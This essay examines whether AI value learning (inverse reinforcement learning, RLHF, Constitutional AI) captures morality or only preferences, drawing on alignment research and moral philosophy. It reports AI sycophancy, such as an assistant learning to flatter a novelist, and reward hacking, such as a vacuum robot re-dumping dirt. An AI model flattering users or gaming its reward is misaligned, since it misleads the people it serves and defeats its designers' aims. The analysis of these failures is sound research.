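# Can machines that learn human values understand morality, or only preferences?

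## How machines learn what people want

Value learning is the attempt to infer, from people's behaviour, ratings or words, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should aim at. Designers turned to it because aims are hard to write down in advance. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire (quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*). Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a system learns something about right and wrong or only what people prefer. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason for it.

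Suppose a man sends an AI assistant the first chapter of his novel and gets back two replies. One praises the chapter. The other also says that the dialogue is stiff and the ending is predictable. He picks the first, and the next week he makes the same kind of choice about his business plan. After enough of these choices, the assistant praises whatever he sends. It has learned something true about him, but it may have learned nothing about honesty, because his choices look the same whether he thought the praise was accurate or just enjoyed it. Researchers call the habit of flattering and affirming users sycophancy.

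### Reward functions

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or answer a number. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make those numbers large, so the result is only as good as the rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Better rules are hard to write by hand even for tasks with no moral content, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). So engineers fit the reward function to evidence about people, taken from observed choices, ratings of paired options, or written principles that a model applies.

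### Observed choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed choices to the reward function that would explain them. The algorithm needs some assumption about how choices relate to reward. The usual one is that the person acts as an expert who gets as much reward as possible; a softer version makes better actions exponentially more likely without making them certain. Even so, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the programmer has to add a rule for choosing among them. (Behaviour is an imperfect guide to preference in other ways too.)

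The machine also has to use what it learns to help the person. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that coffee carries a high reward, but it should help her get coffee rather than seek coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this by recasting the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about that function and receives the same payoff as the person, so both do better when the robot tries to find out what she wants and she teaches it.

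In their toy example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.52 very slightly prefers paperclips. If only her own two items mattered, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But suppose the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely and assumes that she makes whatever she likes best. On seeing two paperclips, it would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, so she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in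 *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later solved larger games of this kind and saw the same pattern, with the human teaching and the robot interpreting her actions as teaching.

θ could be the weight that a person gives to keeping a promise over having a night out, rather than a taste in stationery. The robot would estimate that weight and act on it in the same way. The promise would enter the calculation as a fact about the person rather than as a moral reason, which is a consideration that counts for or against an act whether or not the agent wants it to.

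### Pairwise ratings

Some behaviours, such as a backflip, are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. A neural network fitted a reward function to their answers while a simulated robot trained on the latest version of that function. The contractors then compared new clips of the robot, and the process repeated. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip.

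To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two options, and training adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the left side is 0.75. Then exp(rA) must be three times exp(rB), so the fitted gap rA − rB is ln 3, or about 1.10.

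The formula reduces a hundred people's choices to that gap. Perhaps all 75 found A more truthful, or perhaps 40 did and the other 35 liked its tone or did not read to the end of B. The gap is 1.10 in every case. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no level below which an answer counts as wrong. If both answers help a user cheat his sister, the more polished one still gets the higher reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a fitted reward as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement.

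When a contractor marked two clips as impossible to compare, Christiano and colleagues left that pair out of the data. This does no harm when the task is to teach a backflip, but in a moral dilemma, a rater's refusal to rank the options might be the most informative response they can give.

### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, an AI company, tried replacing human ratings of harm with a short list of principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that invite harm, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complied. They then prompted it to criticise its reply, and it produced a sentence about the neighbour's privacy. Next they prompted it to rewrite the reply to address that criticism. They repeated the cycle with principles drawn at random, then trained the model on the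 revised answers. In a second phase, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used those picks, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a scoring model of the usual kind.

So the training text in the first phase does include a moral reason, since it explicitly mentions the neighbour's privacy, but the second phase reduces that reason to a score again. The method clearly makes the values more legible. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) contrasts the explicit values of a constitution, which anyone can inspect, with the values that large-scale human feedback sets implicitly. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles and admit they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for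 humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles are both useful.

Anthropic now trains its Claude models with a much more discursive document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company uses it to generate training text and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the document is meant to give Claude the "knowledge and understanding" it needs to act well. Stating this aim does not show that the training achieves it.

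Written principles can also lead to flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that would make an automated judge favour flattering answers. They trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasise those values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained using judges instructed to play them down. The effect is modest given that they deliberately looked for values that would encourage flattery. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

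### The order of training

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and in 2026 the ratings come late in its training. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of writing. For Claude Opus 5, this came to more than ten trillion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026). That much writing includes a great deal of moral argument, in which people accuse each other, make excuses, and dispute what they owe to their parents.

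Developers next train the model on example requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. In Lambert's example, a model fresh from pretraining may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned one answers "Paris". Developers then train the model on preferences, using ratings by people or by other models, and afterwards add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code. In several recent recipes, they also train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one, though Lambert stresses that practice still varies considerably.

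This order matters for the novelist's assistant because a pretrained model can already continue an essay arguing that flattery is a form of lying before any rater has compared two of its answers. The ratings then select among ways of talking that the model already has, so "only a model of preferences" describes the paperclip robot better than it describes a language model. But the language model may be able to continue the argument without understanding it.

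The order also complicates the usual explanation of flattery, which is that raters like agreement, the reward model learns to reward it, and training amplifies the tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out this explanation mathematically and identifies the kind of rater bias that makes a learned reward favour agreement over correctness. Raters do show some bias of this kind. *PARROT* (2025), which presents a sycophancy test, cites an earlier estimate by Sharma and colleagues, based on roughly 15,000 comparisons, that matching the user's beliefs raises an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%.

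But the bias depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they get. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. For moral and interpersonal claims that were plainly invalid, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like. It was −2.3% in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values across five countries.

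Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, attack the usual account more directly. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that it would have after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. On the test closest to the novelist's case, which scores advice for undue validation of the user, rates went from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after instruction tuning and then moved little. (On another test, which measures caving in to pushback on mathematical and medical questions, instruction tuning lowered the rate.)

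This is good evidence that the last stage is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that raters' tastes play no part. Lambert notes that large synthetic datasets now work best for instruction tuning on most tasks, and the models that write those examples may have learned raters' tastes in their own training.

### Predicting preferences or building in morality

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the cooperative game above, denies that he wants to put morality into machines. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints the key passage from Russell's 2019 book. When critics ask whose values he means to install, Russell answers that he uses "value" in the economist's sense, for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and that "preferences" would be a clearer word. He proposes that machines "learn to predict better, for each person, which life that person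 would prefer", while treating their predictions as uncertain. He uses "altruism" for the principle that the machine should pursue only those preferences. He also denies that he aims to give machines ethics for resolving moral dilemmas. He says that such dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and that machines could get most of them wrong without catastrophe.

*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, by Vishwanath and Slavkovik, describes machine ethics as the effort to embed ethical theories in machines, which Russell declines to do, and AI alignment as the effort to make systems behave as people intend. Some machine ethicists encode rules beforehand, and one has automated a version of Kant's ethics in formal logic. Others have the machine learn from its surroundings which features of a situation matter morally. Because rules cannot cover every case and nobody controls what a learning machine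 picks up, some systems combine the two approaches. A common target is "functional morality", meaning that a system can detect morally significant situations and make acceptable choices in them. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say that today's self-driving cars already meet this standard to a degree, which suggests that a system can have some functional morality without understanding why running someone over is wrong.

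Alignment researchers mostly avoid ethical theories because philosophers do not agree on one. But Askell and colleagues describe their constitution as setting out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values, so Russell's denial is accurate about his own proposal and much less so about the industry. Even his proposal needs moral principles that do not follow from predictions of what each person prefers. When Gardels pressed him on conflicts between cultures, Russell suggested a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, and added that one person's right to life trumps another's religious belief.

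A system with only the predictor might well be enough to avert the danger that most concerns Russell. Nearly everyone prefers that humanity survive, and a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to ask before doing anything drastic. It is harder to justify trusting what such a system says. The novelist's assistant is candid only to the extent that he picks candid replies, so its praise is no evidence that his chapter is good. Knowing him better could make its feedback less reliable. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

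A defender of value learning will say that this assistant has learned badly. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, imagines an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reward-seeker would try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat the word as a clue to something hidden and so would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it. One commenter doubted that any machine could tell the label from what it stands for. On the defender's view, the novelist's picks are weak evidence of what he wants, which is presumably to write a good novel, so the assistant would put the criticism back in.

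That seems right about this novelist, but he might have thought it over and still prefer praise to the truth. An assistant following an accurate model of his preferences would then flatter him. If he asked it to help him deceive his publisher, it would help with the lie, unless someone had already decided that the publisher's preferences count too, and how much.

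## How a moral judgement differs from a preference

Whether the publisher's preferences count is a moral question, and no record of the novelist's choices can settle it. People who complain that a machine has learned preferences but not morality usually have three features of moral judgement in mind. First, moral judgements require reasons, so someone who calls an act wrong should be able to explain what makes it wrong, and should judge the next act the same way unless the facts differ. Second, moral judgements apply to other people, so anyone who thinks lying is wrong thinks that others should not lie either. Third, people can judge their own wants to be wrong.

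The philosopher Peter Railton argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020) that nobody can settle the ethics of AI by sampling opinion, because people use morality to criticise their opinions and preferences. Average opinion two or three hundred years ago was very different, and most people now think it has improved in some ways.

A taste for coffee has none of the three marks. A woman who likes coffee needs no reason for liking it, can stop liking it tomorrow without having made a mistake, and does not think tea drinkers are doing anything wrong.

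The smoker who wishes to stop is a harder case. He condemns his own desire to smoke, for reasons such as his health and the expense. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the similar case of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it, and points out that a single ranking of options has trouble representing this conflict. But the smoker's wish to quit is a matter of prudence, and he need not think that anyone else should quit. Condemning one's own desire is therefore not enough to make a judgement moral. If he wants to quit because the smoke sets off his daughter's asthma, he probably thinks that another father in his position should quit too, which would make his judgement a moral one.

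A man may enjoy seeing a colleague humiliated and have no wish to change. His enjoyment concerns another person, but it otherwise resembles the taste for coffee, since he does not think that anyone else ought to share it. The judgement that he is doing wrong applies to him whether he accepts it or not. An observer can criticise the smoker by pointing to the smoker's own wants, but none of this man's wants count against humiliation.

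These marks identify moral judgements, including mistaken ones. Someone who thinks his neighbours' private lives are wicked may have reasons, apply them to everyone and hold himself to the same rule, and still be badly wrong. Law and etiquette are also supposed to have authority over others. Railton observes that people still distinguish morality from both (even young children separate moral rules from conventional ones). He also adds some features of content: moral thinking gives equal weight to everyone affected, looks for mutual benefit, and treats people as ends rather than mere means.

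Moral judgements and preferences also overlap, since a woman who thinks lying is wrong will usually prefer not to lie.

### The argument for "only preferences"

The usual case against value learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A value learner's data are people's choices and ratings.
2. Choices and ratings show what people want, not what is right.
3. Nothing in the fitting separates the two.
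4. So a value learner learns only preferences.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Designers who try to avoid moral questions by having a machine learn from examples still have to decide whose conduct it should copy, and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths.

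The premise about data fits the paperclip robot but not a language model, whose pretraining text includes moral argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that by imitating human writing, such models may come to approximate the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest". It also found the models of the time unreliable on subtle moral questions, though that finding may be out of date. Even the ratings often record something other than what the raters want. When a company asks which of two answers is more truthful, a rater can pick the one she finds duller. The paper calls this a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, meaning a judgement of how well something meets a particular standard.

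Still, a library of moral argument contains what people have believed about right and wrong, including their mistakes. If a model were trained only on writing from 1750, its training data would include many confident defences of slavery.

Some preferences are moral, so a choice can show more than what someone wants. Someone who finds a wallet and posts it back with the cash inside may prefer to return it because the money is not hers, in which case her choice is evidence of a moral view. But someone who returned it only because she had noticed a security camera would have made the same choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts career ahead of relationships, which looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

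Gabriel's point about mistakes shows that "people returned the wallet" does not entail "people ought to return wallets", but it does not rule out learning about morality from what people do. A thermometer reading does not entail the temperature either, yet it is good evidence if the thermometer is reliable. Similarly, if people are fairly reliable about right and wrong, their considered choices are evidence about right and wrong as well as about themselves, though those choices cannot establish that people are reliable.

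The premise about fitting is the most interesting one, because predicting accurately in new situations may require a model to represent people's reasons. Sotala gives the example of American property law, which once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, partly because every transcontinental flight would otherwise have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. A model that had learned only to rank owners' control above everyone else's access would have expected the law to ground the planes, but one that had also learned why owners cared about the air over their houses could have seen that a high-flying plane posed very little threat to what they cared about.

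So training a model to predict choices well pushes it somewhat toward representing reasons, at least when the training includes enough unfamiliar cases. But this applies to bad reasons too. To predict the choices of a manager who turns down applicants with foreign names, a model has to capture his prejudice as accurately as his respect for qualifications. It represents both as causes of his choices, weighted by how much each influences him, and fitting the model to those choices doesn't identify the prejudice as a reason he ought to drop.

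A system trained on text and ratings can learn what people think is right, and possibly why they think so, which is much more than a ranking of preferences. But predicting people accurately is not enough to distinguish their good moral reasons from their bad ones.

### Goals and mistakes

People's choices show what they want only if the observer adds assumptions of her own, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

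A person's behaviour can be explained in two parts. The reward function, R, describes what he wants. The planner, p, describes how he turns wants into actions, including his good sense and his biases. Together they produce his policy, π, which is what he does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and must infer R and p from it.

Suppose the smoker has a packet on the table, and let the reward function R give smoking +1 and abstaining −1. If he is perfectly rational, he chooses the action with the higher reward and smokes. Now suppose the signs are reversed, so that smoking gets −1 and abstaining +1, and he is perfectly irrational, always choosing what he wants least. He still smokes. In symbols, let p be the rational planner and π his behaviour, and define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two explanations agree about every act in every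 situation, so watching him for longer will not show which is right. Yet a machine that accepted the first would buy him cigarettes, while one that accepted the second would throw them away.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the observed acts regardless. More data will not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows exactly what the person will do. A machine that guesses wrong could also fall far short of the best result. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its shortfall is at least half the greatest possible.

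Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the explanation. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and his actions are hard-wired. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, exactly what he then does.

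A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how biased the person is, and where. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a shopper would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer and support this with qualitative arguments, but they concede that someone could rig a programming language to make the sensible explanation short. Counting a program's running time along with its length does not remove the problem.

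Simplicity helps us choose between explanations of people's behaviour once we have settled how rational they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, or she may have wanted only that exact sequence of purchases. If she is choosing sensibly, simplicity favours the first explanation, but it cannot establish that she is choosing sensibly.

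Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner needs normative assumptions for this, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's lapses and often agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, the smoker may light up out of habit because habits save the effort of planning, and a decision he makes after long thought is better evidence of what he wants. This assumption may well rule out the perfectly irrational smoker, but it is itself normative, so using it means accepting the result rather than refuting it.

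Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. The comparison is apt, but their "ought" is only the person's own reward function. The assumptions they call for would let a machine work out that the smoker's evening cigarette is a lapse and that the man who enjoys humiliating his colleague makes no mistake in pursuing what he wants. A machine could have every assumption it needs to learn people's goals and still have no view about whether those goals are decent.

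One of their examples bears more directly on moral judgement. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same move. Alice reasons from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell the two apart, provided they knew what its parts represented. Similarly, two people may both refuse to lie, one because of the harm and the other because of the risk of getting caught.

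A language model has extra evidence, because people write so much about each other's mistakes. It can learn to predict whether they will call a choice a lapse or a considered decision. But someone still has to decide whether to trust those verdicts.

### What else a system could aim at

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind most value learning preferentism, and describe it as a cluster of four theses:

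- People's behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
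- A system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

They reject all four, at least as general principles. They argue against the first that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that some values resist a common scale. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may have no ranking of the two. They object to the second because expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. The man who enjoys humiliation could follow the theory perfectly. The third is a problem because a person's preferences change, which makes them an unsteady target. The fourth, combining preferences, can leave out moral claims. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the legal and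 moral claims of the people who own the copyright.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with the standards that suit its social role, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. The paper suggests that a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, puts their values ahead of their passing requests, and may refuse to help them harm others. Such an assistant would tell a novelist that his dialogue is stiff because a good reader of manuscripts does that, regardless of which replies the novelist tends to pick.

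This is a clear improvement for the novelist. Whether it works in general depends on the role, because there are also standards for being a good propagandist, and meeting them is not admirable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on negotiation to exclude bad roles. That is a moral test of a sort, though animals and people not yet born cannot take part in it.

Gabriel sorts the options differently, into six things that "alignment" could mean. These meanings lead to different results when applied to a smoker who has said he wants to quit and now asks his assistant for cigarettes, and to a man who wants help humiliating a colleague.

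| Target | The system does | The smoker | The man with the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | It orders cigarettes | It helps |
| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | It orders his usual brand | It helps, and makes sure the colleague suffers |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | It orders more before he runs out | It helps, and looks for further chances |
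| Informed preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | It probably orders nicotine patches | It helps, if he would still want this |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for me | It tries to keep him off cigarettes | It depends on whether cruelty is bad for him |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It may order them, if he harms nobody else | It refuses, if the morality in question condemns cruelty |

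The smoker's case depends on the difference between what he does and what he would want on reflection. The other man's case may not change until the last row. Gabriel cites Hume for the general point that someone can be fully informed, reason well and still have any goal, including harming others. A person's interest doesn't settle what is right either, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours principles that let a person direct the system within moral limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. The phrase "as the individual or society defines it" leaves open whose morality the system should follow, and Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing.

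### Learning values as explicit structures

If the problem with a fitted reward is that it reduces everything to one number, a designer could keep the values separate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They distinguish what a value means in a given setting from how much a particular person cares about it. Experts compare options on one value at a time, and an algorithm learns a scoring rule for that value. A second step uses a person's choices to infer the weight she gives to each score.

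Their running example is a driver choosing between two routes based on two values, efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Scores nearer zero are better. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, the value she weights more heavily. An observer who saw only her choice might have concluded that she simply prefers motorways.

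Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights need careful reading because they depend on the units. If the fuel cost were measured in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve to −1.0 and −0.6. With the same weights, the totals would be −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, and she would take the city route. Until someone fixes the scales, therefore, "efficiency matters twice as much to her" is not a fact about her conscience.

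Unlike ordinary reward fitting, the method separates one value from another, but only because people supply the list of values in advance and ask the experts about each in turn. The list includes efficiency as well as sustainability, and if someone added "cruelty", the same procedure could learn which acts are crueller and how much a given person enjoys them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone involved understands each value in roughly the same way. They acknowledge that this can fail, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. Many moral disagreements are of this kind. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of a road network modelled on Shanghai's, so it has not yet been tried on people who choose inconsistently.

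Edelman and colleagues want richer structures, which they call thick models of value. The name comes from philosophy, which distinguishes thin concepts such as "better", which only evaluate, from thick ones such as "honest" or "cruel", which also describe. A thick model would record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or cares about her health so that she can be there for her children. A bare ranking leaves out these reasons. When one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth and another wants limits on it to protect people's dignity, a preference model records two opposite rankings, much as it would for coffee and tea, and it represents the abolition of slavery as a change in taste.

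Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of written constitutions, which put values into words without explaining what a value is or how one value supports another. Thick models would include that explanation, but they admit that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. More structure would not guarantee better morals either. An aristocratic code of honour, including its rules on duelling, has plenty of internal reasons and would make a very thick model. Such a model would at least contain stated reasons that people can dispute, which are missing from a fitted gap between two answers.

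### The preferentist's best reply

A careful preferentist would remove the effects of ignorance and addiction from people's raw choices, include their preferences about their own preferences, and count what they want for others. On this view, the data already include morality, because people who care about justice prefer just outcomes. If critics want to add a value that nobody would prefer even on reflection, the preferentist can fairly ask where they got it and why anyone should build a machine around it.

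Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting people's preferences requires standards that the preferences themselves don't provide. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice, and a ranking of options doesn't show how to decide either. Even asking good questions requires a theory of value. For example, to find out whether a person has integrity, an interviewer must already know to ask about keeping promises under pressure.

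The preferentist can reply that these standards can come from people too. This works for the smoker, who himself says that his cravings should not count, but it fails for the contented man in the office, whose preferences may survive any amount of information and reflection. The preferentist can let the colleague's preferences outweigh his, though designers would still have to decide how much his pleasure should count. But she is then relying on the principle that everyone's preferences matter, which she did not get from his preferences. The principle may be correct, but it looks like a moral judgement, because she applies it to him whatever he prefers.

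### If there are no moral facts

Some readers will suspect that the complaint that machines learn "only preferences" assumes moral facts exist. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and the main positions explain the difference between a moral judgement and a preference in different ways.

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a moral judgement is an attempt to get such a fact right, like a judgement about the weather, whereas a taste for coffee is not true or false. If realists are correct, a machine could have a perfect model of what people want and still be mistaken about whether cruelty is wrong.

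Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable reasoning procedure, for instance the principles people would agree on if they had to justify themselves to each other. On this view, a moral judgement must be justifiable through that procedure, whereas a preference need not be. The man's enjoyment of humiliation is not justifiable in this way, because he could not defend it to his colleague. A system that predicts what each person wants has not carried out the procedure, though its predictions might be useful inputs to it.

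Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than report facts, but most still distinguish moral attitudes from preferences. Someone who condemns cruelty opposes it for everyone, herself included, even in an imagined case where she has come to enjoy it. A preference for coffee doesn't extend to other people or to imagined cases where she has stopped liking it. For an expressivist, a system that recorded both attitudes on one scale would have missed this difference in structure, which doesn't depend on there being moral facts.

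So the criticism holds on all three views. It holds in part even for someone who thinks that all moral claims are false. He cannot say that the machine has missed a moral truth, but he can still notice that people reason about cruelty in ways they do not reason about coffee, and that a model made up only of rankings leaves this out. The criticism would fail only if "cruelty is wrong" meant no more than "I prefer that there be no cruelty", which is hard to believe. People who disagree about cruelty plainly contradict each other, whereas someone who says she likes coffee does not contradict someone who says he doesn't. The smoker with the asthmatic daughter can also say, without confusion, that he wants a cigarette and that it would be wrong to have one.

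Gabriel thinks the dispute over moral facts has limited significance for alignment, because designers can only ever align a system with beliefs about value. Railton, a realist, comes to a similar practical view in the Future of Life Institute interview. He points out that pragmatists and constructivists could accept most of what he says about moral criticism. Since his own theory may be wrong, he would rather have machines that do well across a range of reasonable theories.

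They are probably right about the engineering, but the dispute matters more for deciding what a machine has learned. Suppose a system had learned the moral beliefs of 1750 perfectly, including the defences of slavery. A realist would say that it had learned some falsehoods, and a constructivist that it had learned principles people could not have justified to the slaves. An expressivist would condemn those beliefs as firmly as either of them, and none of the three would excuse them because the system had copied them accurately.

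## Moral learning in people and in machines

Children in 1750 learned the moral beliefs of the people around them, yet some grew up to oppose slavery, so they must have done more than copy. Moral learning means becoming better at noticing moral reasons and responding to them, through experience, teaching or reflection. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes a very similar goal for machines, a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately.

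Suppose a four-year-old girl stops hitting her little brother. If her parents took away her pudding each time she hit him, she may have been conditioned, and the hitting may return when the penalties stop. Or she may have learned what her parents approve of, and might still hit him at the house of an aunt who finds it funny. She may also have learned a fact about morality, that people consider hitting wrong because it hurts. Knowing this need not change how she behaves, just as an anthropologist can learn such facts about a society whose morals she rejects. But if the change came from moral learning, the girl holds back because hitting hurts her brother, and she will probably be gentler with the cat too.

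Her parents see the same good behaviour in every case. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to remove the reward, change what the adults approve of, or introduce a new victim. (The explanations can also be true together, since losing her pudding may be what first makes her look at her brother's face.)

### Helping without a reward

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 children aged 18 months, who were barely talking. The children watched a man they had just met do ten tasks, each of which had a problem version and a control version. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. In the control versions, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped the doors while trying to put the magazines on top of the cabinet. Each child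 saw the problem version of five tasks and the control version of the other five.

In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem, so a liking for picking things up can't explain their behavior. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and they took about five seconds on average to help. The man gave no reward or praise, and 84% of the helpful acts came before he had looked at the child or said anything.

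The children's parents might have rewarded helping at home, though. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested how rewards affect helping. An experimenter dropped things and reached for them. When children handed them back, she gave some a cube that worked a jingling toy, praised others, and did not respond to the rest. After helping five times, each child had nine more chances to help, without reward or praise, and could play with a musical toy instead of helping. Children who had received no response helped 89% of the time and those who had been praised 81%, but those who had received cubes helped only 53% of the time.

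If rewards had created the helping, we would not expect the rewarded children to end up helping least. A defender of conditioning can reply that behaviour usually fades once the rewards stop. That would explain a fall to the level of the children who never got a cube, but not a fall well below it, unless disappointment also reduced their helping. Each group had only 12 children. The experiment also left out 18 others who clung to a parent or helped too rarely, so the result applies to toddlers who are already keen to help.

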